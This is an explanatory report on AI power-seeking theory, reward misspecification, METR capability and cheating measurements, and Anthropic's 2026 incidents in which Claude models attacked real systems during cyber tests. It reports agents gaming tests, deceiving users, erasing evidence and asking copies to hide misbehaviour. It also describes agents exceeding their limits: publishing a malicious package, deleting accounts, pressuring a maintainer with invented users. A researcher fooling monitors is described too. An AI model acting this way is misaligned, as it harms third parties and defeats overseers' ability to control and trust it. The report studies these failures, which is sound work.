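Now suppose the room on the left is a permanent "off" state and the agent could end up in 999 other places instead. If the reward for each place is drawn in the same way, "off" will be the best place only once in a thousand draws. Similarly, in the game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final states available. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future will therefore do best by staying alive, though few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

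This calculation needs only a map of which states lead to which. Control engineers use the same kind of map in reachability analysis to check whether any path leads to an unsafe state, while Turner and colleagues use it to work out where most goals would lead an agent.

An action that gives an agent more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an example in which a robot can take a route with a power of 3/4 or one with a power of 2/3. The route with more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it leads to three final states and the robot can reach two of them more directly by the other route.

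### Are real goals like random draws?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards and that some of the swapped versions of a reward are far more likely than others, but they reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

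Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks we learn little about what an agent is likely to do by counting the ways to swap the values of its options. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding more crimes increases the number of swaps that make a crime the best option, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit one.

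Thorstad also imagines replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland had nine final states and the rest of the world had three, the same counting would put the best state in Dreamland three times in four. Either developers could make most agents harmless by adding pointless states, or a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, and the number of states would be a poor guide to what it will do. This is a serious problem for using the theorem to estimate probabilities, because the result depends on how finely the analyst divides up the world.

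The theorem is more useful as a warning that developers who know little about what goals a system has learned can't assume it will let them switch it off. The next step in the argument, as described in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), is that developers should not be extremely confident before release that training has removed a default tendency. Tarsney is unsure how hard removing it will be. Thorstad is more optimistic, partly because GPT-4o, when asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. That is some evidence that the model understood what people want, but a refusal in conversation doesn't show how the same model would behave during a long task with tools.

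Another common objection is that trained systems are rarely optimal. Later theorems by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, and by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, extend the results to some suboptimal systems and to agents that learn goals in training. The counting argument does not require optimal decisions, provided that swapping the rewards is enough to redirect the system's choices. Whether real training works this way is an empirical question.

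### Gallow's weaker and different tendencies

Something can be useful to have but not worth the trouble of getting. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of being a billionaire, which would help with many of a philosopher's aims but take too long to achieve. A robot whose only goal is to bring milk from the shop as soon as possible would likewise lose time by gathering resources first.

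Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices those desires would make rational. In a one-off decision between any two actions with different expected results, the desires are equally likely to favour either action. Gallow does find three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later.

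The bias against chance arises because a gamble averages over several outcomes, so its expected value is less likely to be extreme. Suppose an agent chooses between one certain outcome and two gambles, each an even chance between two other outcomes. If the values of all five outcomes follow the same bell curve, the certain outcome is best about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. This difference is too small to support a confident prediction about any one agent.

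The bias towards more choices resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival, resources or power in the ordinary sense. Gaining control over people could reduce an agent's choices, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

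One-off decisions leave out the main reason for gathering resources, which is to use them later. Gallow's analysis covers this reason, because the bias Gallow finds towards having more choices later comes from decisions made in sequence, but the result depends on which decisions the agent faces. Replying to critics in *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow admits to having no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision, and asks anyone who objects to the random desires to say what probabilities they would use instead. That is a fair request, since a claim about what most agents would do needs some way of counting agents.

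Tarsney defends more of the original idea. He uses decision trees and arbitrary preferences over final outcomes to show that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's final goals. The prediction is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In the fork example, a path to three of four rooms includes the best room 75% of the time, while a path to 99 of 100 rooms would include it 99% of the time. An agent that could gain the power to secure almost any outcome would have a reason to gain it under almost any goal, but an agent choosing between two modest advantages might have no reason to prefer either.

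### Putting the two theorems together

The theorems make different assumptions about the world, so they can't simply be combined to show that a sufficiently general agent must know what its off switch does and would, for most goals, try to stop anyone from using it. Such an agent would have some of the knowledge that Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can always return to any state, and their method relies on goals that repeat the same action many times. A permanent shutdown doesn't fit, because the agent can't return from it to repeat the action.

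Turner and colleagues' argument about shutdown depends on the shutdown being permanent. They prove that if an agent can move between two states with certainty in one step each way, the states have almost the same power. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So an agent certain of an immediate restart would lose very little power by being switched off. In practice, operators decide whether and when to restart a system, and they may change its goals first. Neither theorem includes these operators, so researchers have to test how trained systems respond to them.

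## Experiments that measure how failures change with capability

Researchers who test trained systems of increasing capability can measure how often the systems fail, how consistently they fail in the same way, and how much harm each failure does. Most experiments measure only one of these, though the three can change in different directions. For example, an agent that makes half as many mistakes may still do more damage if people give it access to more important systems.

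### Four simulations with faulty rewards

Researchers had collected many anecdotes about reward hacking before anyone systematically studied how it changes with capability. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents on nine proxy rewards that were deliberately a little wrong, then scored the same agents on the true reward. The agents were trained in four simulations, where they drove cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules in a pandemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

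Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural networks, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases:

| Simulation | What was wrong with the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
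| Traffic | Used average speed in place of commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| Pandemic | Gave too little weight to health | No fall |
| Pandemic | Ignored political cost | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Gave too little weight to smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalised shooting | No fall |
| Diabetes | Used medical risk in place of cost | Gradual fall |

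Some of these failures are worse than others. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward fell only because it represented a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Many patients would prefer the treatment the larger networks gave.

A faulty proxy did no harm in four cases. In Riverraid, for example, the agents earned proxy reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so their game scores rose too.

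Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways, each in one simulation. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left its proxy reward about the same and lowered its true reward. Testing more of the population for infection, which gave the pandemic agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. Training the Riverraid agent for longer on the reward that undervalued smooth movement improved the true reward at first and then reduced it, even though larger networks had done no harm with that reward. One simulation for each is thin evidence, but the results suggest that the effect isn't limited to network size. The effect also doesn't require visible planning, since all these agents learned a policy directly and had no separate world model.

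### The traffic controller

In one traffic simulation, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. The agent controls the acceleration of the remaining cars. It observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The designers want short commutes and little acceleration, but the proxy rewards a high average speed.

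Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway cars no longer had to make room. The average speed rose because there were many more cars on the highway than on the ramp, but the average commute got longer, since the people on the ramp were stuck.

Average speed and average commute time can both rise, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have a mile to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 25 mph and arrive in 2.4 minutes. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 mph and arrive in 2 minutes, and the average speed rises from 25 to 28.6 mph. But if the stopped car takes an hour to arrive, the average commute doubles to 4.8 minutes.

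In the heated room, the sensor trick became worthwhile only when the planner planned three hours ahead. On the ramp, every agent could stop, and stopping scored better than merging, but only the larger networks learned to do it. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition. They warn that someone who had tested only the smaller networks and extrapolated the trend would not have predicted it.

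A control engineer checking for collisions would have found nothing wrong with a car standing still on a ramp. An alignment researcher asking how an agent could raise the average speed might well have thought of keeping slow cars off the road, but couldn't have said how large a network would have to be to learn this strategy.

Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward isn't a reliable safeguard either. The two were positively correlated in most of the cases where agents hacked the proxy, though not for the average-speed proxy. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. On at least one task, each detector had less than a 60% chance of rating a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random good one, compared with 50% for guessing. Designers who can't perfect the proxy or detect the hacking could limit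 capability instead, and one theorem implies that under certain assumptions they have to.

### Cheating by language-model agents

Tests are also a proxy for whether a program works, and language-model agents have learned to exploit them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On its standard setup, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

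This looks like a continuation of the trend in the simulations, but Pan and colleagues changed an agent's capability while keeping its reward the same, whereas Sol differs from earlier models in both training and capability. METR also did not think Sol's abilities went significantly beyond those of the best existing models. Capability alone therefore probably doesn't explain the record. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

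The length of the task seems to matter too, as *SpecBench* found, and OpenAI has linked longer tasks to more boundary-breaking by its agents.

### Consistent and erratic errors

An agent that has learned to stop its car on the ramp keeps doing so. Language models are less predictable, and can give a different answer each time somebody asks the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of their error is consistent and how much is erratic, using a standard formula:

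error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely individual results spread around that average. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, which gives the erratic share of the error. Suppose several agents each try to bring a room to 20°C, and each alternates between two results:

| Temperatures reached | Bias² | Variance | Error | Erratic share |
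|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 17 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 16 or 20 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 18 or 21 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 17 or 23 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The agent that reaches 18 or 21 has less bias and less variance than the one that reaches 16 or 20, but its erratic share is higher because its bias is so small. The erratic share can therefore rise even as behaviour becomes steadier.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing bugs in real software, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities and found the same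 pattern with two alternative formulas.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The erratic share rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, for every frontier model and task tested. Harder questions need more reasoning, so this could simply mean that models are more erratic on hard questions. To check, the researchers split each model's answers to the same question at the median length. Errors in the longer answers were more erratic, even though the two halves were about equally accurate. The researchers found the same when they split attempts at the same software task by the number of actions.

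Even this comparison doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. A model may instead reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the erratic share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That fits the idea that unusually long reasoning is partly a result of going wrong.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more erratic on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. On the science questions, reasoning length predicted the erratic share of errors better than size did, because Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same share at a given length.

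Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then had to find that point using its own predictions. Larger networks came closer to it, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers think the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

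Comparisons between models of different ability need care because a higher pass rate can by itself raise the erratic share. If an agent passes a software test with probability p, its squared error on that test averages 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias² and p(1 − p) is variance. The erratic share is therefore p, so it rises from 30% to 90% when the pass rate does. This can't explain the result for length, since the longer attempts were no more successful than the shorter ones.

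### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They reason that very few of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed objective, so a model won't do so unless training makes it. If they are right, failures in which a system plans towards the wrong objective, which concern Carlsmith and others, are the less likely kind.

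The biggest weakness in this conclusion, which they acknowledge, is that they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they don't think the targets were meaningfully wrong. They divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what people intended. More capability can reduce the model's deviation and its variance, but it can't correct the objective. Suppose a faulty objective contributes 4 units of error and erratic behaviour contributes 16, so that consistent error is 20% of the total. If a better model cuts the erratic part to 1 unit, the consistent share rises to 80%, even though total error falls from 20 units to 5.

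Pan and colleagues' traffic agent is an example of this. The two papers are consistent because one studied good targets and the other studied bad ones. The outcome for a particular system depends on which kind of target it has, and designers often can't tell in advance.

An agent can have a consistent aim and still produce inconsistent results. An agent trying to pass a hidden test might exploit a bug in one run, look for the answer in another, and run out of time in a third. The formula would count much of its error as erratic, even though its aim was the same each time. The experiments measured which answers were right and which software tests passed, so they can't show whether varying results came from varying aims.

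The incidents of mid-2026 only partly fit the prediction. Sol cheated in different ways in different tasks, but for the same purpose, a better score. In July many OpenAI agents took part in the same break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which is hard to describe as random error. Incidents become famous because they are striking, so a few of them can't show what most failures look like, but they suggest that the exception for faulty targets covers some of the most serious cases. This is consistent with Hägele and colleagues' view that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

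### How METR measures the length of tasks

The models in that study date from 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks. The best-known measure of this progress, METR's time horizon, rates the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long a skilled person would need. It is unrelated to a planning horizon, and it isn't the time an agent can work unattended. In this report's terms, it measures capability, although people have a reason to give more autonomy to an agent that can finish longer tasks.

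METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Pay skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, use estimates.
2. Run the agent six times on each task, and check the runs for cheating.
3. Fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
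4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so each doubling counts equally. Suppose an agent's curve gives it a 90% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 10% on a 16-hour task. Its 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is about 32 minutes.

In January METR (2026) updated its set of tasks and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. The table gives some of these figures, together with later ones for Claude Opus 4.6, which come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and for GPT-5.6 Sol:

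| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
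| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimates became so uncertain because the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours with this set unreliable. Reward hacking also made Sol's capability hard to measure, because the estimate varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR treated cheating. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures for Sol as a robust measurement.

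METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR had estimated a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023.

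### Failure rates on real work

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time isn't reliable performance, and that the graph of 80% horizons looks much less dramatic. METR replies to similar complaints that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could skew the result. That is a good reason not to publish the number, but people who need a dependable system still lack the figure that matters most to them.

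The tasks are also tidier than most work because METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often entangled with one another, and people may disagree about whether a task was done well.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal data to estimate how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon for this work was therefore probably only a few hours in October, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.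 The comparison isn't exact, because the companies and METR choose and score tasks differently, but both sets of figures show rapid improvement.

Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Failure rates for a given task have therefore fallen as agents improved, but the rate users see also depends on which tasks they hand over. A team that gave its agents two-to-four-hour tasks would have seen 77% of those tasks fail in March and 54% in October. If it had moved up to four-to-eight-hour tasks by October, 65% would have failed. A team that always chose tasks at the 50% horizon would see half of them fail however capable its agents became.

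METR's data also give limited evidence of how consistently an agent succeeds or fails. An earlier estimate put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, two thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved. By the squared-error formula, only about 17% of its error would be erratic. But every failed attempt is scored zero, so the scores don't show whether the agent made the same mistake in all six attempts or a different one each time.

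### Deception and overreach on hard tasks

A failed task may be harmless if the agent stops or admits that it is stuck. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions instead, some of them egregious, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Overreach means knowingly going beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) or using resources the agent wasn't supposed to have. Deception includes lying to users and erasing evidence.

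METR was not aware of any case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents did acquire access, but because it was useful for their current task, which is a narrower pattern than the one in Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals. One would expect roughly this behaviour from systems whose training rewarded them for finishing tasks, though METR's finding doesn't establish the cause.

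METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents managed to disable monitors or erase evidence from their logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The list can't show how the rate of such behaviour changes with capability. METR picked 18 of the cases because they were interesting, from more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, and that number may reflect Anthropic's openness as much as its models' behaviour. METR also can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

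A fall in detected incidents would also be hard to interpret. METR says that if future models appear to behave much better, they may have learned to avoid detection. In its evaluation of Sol, METR was partly reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. OpenAI's own incidents included some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

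### How much harm each failure does

Neither the erratic share nor the time horizon measures harm. A slightly wrong answer in a science quiz counts the same as an absurdly wrong one, and an agent that fails a task by deleting the user's files gets the same zero as one that gives up. Pan and colleagues' true reward comes closer because it measures how much worse the outcome is for the people in the simulation, but it covers only the outcomes the researchers thought to include.

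METR grades incidents by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them. The lowest grade covers agents that stay within the bounds of their task, and the highest covers agents that could resist an active investigation or an effort to shut them down. On this scale, the same kind of misconduct is more serious when the agent is more capable, because a more capable agent is harder to stop. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

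Monitoring limits the harm if it works. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past its monitors as a misbehaving model might, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the researcher planned this in private notes, and METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered those notes. Models at the time needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so they would have had much more trouble planning in private.

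The consistency of errors affects which other safeguards help. Suppose three agents answer the same question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the user takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time if all three make the same mistake on the same questions. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. They add that averaging is rarely practical for an agent acting in the world, because nobody can undo its actions and let it try again.

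Erratic failures can be just as dangerous as consistent ones when an agent has enough access and people run it often enough. If an agent has a 1% chance of sending a disastrous command on each run, the chance of at least one disaster in 300 independent runs is 95%. Making the agent ten times more reliable would reduce that to 26%, but if people responded by running it ten times as often, the chance would return to 95%. Requiring a person to approve that one command could prevent most of these disasters without making the agent any more reliable.

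## The 2026 Claude incidents: acting on a wrong picture of the surroundings

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, with no person approving their commands. The tests used a common format called capture-the-flag, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag, from a target machine. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access. They actually had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

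Anthropic learned of the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its own agents had broken out of a test. Anthropic then searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

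### What the models did

| Model | Why it left the intended target | How it described the real systems | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made the target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
| Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag there | Real, but included in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
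| Mythos 5 | It had a plan that used the internet | Simulated | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | The target shut down after 24 hours | Simulated, until it recognised a real company's name | It stopped by itself |

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI removed it within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database. Early on, the model had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

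The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into an unrelated company's system while looking for its missing target. Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked the real company in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

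### How the diagnosis changed

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been following instructions and arguably had good reason to think the real systems were simulated. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to the models' reasoning as well as the open connection.

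The full assessment followed on 9 September. In it, Anthropic attributes the models' behaviour to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also admits that in July it relied on what Claude had written to make overly strong claims about what Claude believed.

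Besides reading the transcripts, the researchers inserted questions partway through copies of them and reran the models from chosen points with edited evidence. They also used interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a network's internal activity into words.

In one experiment, separate instances of Mythos 5 assessed the original's tool results one at a time, without seeing the rest of the transcript. They judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the task, the original had clearly called the results real only 1% of the time. It had described them as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question of whether they were real the other 27%.

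The comparison is a little unfair because the separate instances had to give a verdict and the original did not. But even when the original took a position, it called the evidence real less than 2% of the time.

A bigger complication is that the separate instances hadn't read the instruction about having no internet access. A model that has read it can reasonably require more evidence before concluding that it is on the real internet. Suppose it starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulated one. Ten results would make the odds about even, and twenty would make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. But this calculation treats the results as independent, and a single good enough simulation would produce all of them. Mythos 5 wrote at one point that it was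 in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". So the gap between 79% and 1% isn't enough on its own to tell bias from a strong starting assumption.

Other experiments separate the two better. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. Within 200 actions the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. A fair reading of the evidence would have raised the figure. Telling the model that its operators wouldn't see the answer raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%. When it admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of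 the time.

The edited replays are the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. Researchers added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. It then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

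Anthropic's interpretability tools gave weaker evidence. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, 44 carried an internal signal that one tool translated as "this is real". The tool can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own.

### How a plan can shape the picture behind it

A sensor fault can't explain these results, because Mythos 5 received correct information that other instances of the same model could interpret. By contrast, MCAS kept pushing the nose down because its only angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and Cruise's car drove on after its sensors had detected only a raised leg.

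In an LQG controller, the objective has no effect on the estimate. An engineer could make the penalty for error ten times larger, and the filter would still produce the same estimate from the same readings and commands.

In a language-model agent, one network both interprets the evidence and chooses the next action, and training rewards the outcome of the whole process. Suppose that training has also made the agent reluctant to attack real systems. It then has to stop and fail the task if it concludes that a system is real, but can carry on if it concludes that the system is simulated. This can bias it towards concluding that systems are simulated. The self-driving planners had a milder form of this problem, because searching many plans tends to find one whose results the model predicts too favourably. In a language-model agent, the selection affects the description of the present as well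 as the prediction of the future.

The internal research model's behaviour fits this explanation. It spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) working out whether the internet was real, and judged 31% of the evidence to be real, while a separate instance put the figure at 66%. In replays it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real systems, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. Researchers also tried adding an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, which meant it no longer needed a picture of its surroundings in which it could continue. Replayed with that instruction from the point where it found its target gone, it gave up within four turns every time.

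Anthropic had been encouraged in July by the model's decision to stop, but that decision also turned out to be partly luck. In replays from the moment it recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, half of the runs would still be going after about 120 actions. If the chances are closely linked, as Anthropic thinks possible, some runs might never stop.

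### Momentum

Carrying out a plan also seems to make it harder to abandon. Researchers inserted into the Mythos 5 transcript a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in the transcript. That rate fell to 55% one turn later and 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also found it in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

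The same thing happened in a separate case in July, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 on another capture-the-flag task and had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented user accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

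Anthropic replayed that run with a warning that real people could be hurt. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model began the attack in 13% of replays with the warning, down from 83% without it. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, or 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. It seemed to take its own progress notes as evidence that the plan was sound.

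iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". It nevertheless took the developers for part of the exercise. It had accepted most of the evidence and held on to the one mistake that the plan depended on.

### Knowing the target was real

Better recognition of reality would not have helped with Opus 4.7, which answered 89% of the time that the company was real when asked during the attack. Asked whether it had permission to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time, usually on the assumption that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, because the name matched and the site was reachable from the exercise. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. But it raised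 ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

The replays confirmed that the model's behaviour depended on permission. With the unedited transcript, it accessed the real site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. Adding a notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and the remaining access was mostly harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

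A safety engineer could treat this as a missing constraint, since none of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", because a claim like "you do not have internet access" becomes false if someone misconfigures the network. It also asks them to check that every task has a solution, because an agent whose target has gone offline will often look for another way to finish.

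### Possible causes in training

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it regrets releasing the second of the two versions of Mythos 5 it had trained. The first version's training included exercises with impossible tasks, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second version's training left these out. Staff worried that such exercises made the model lazy, and they found the second version much more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation.

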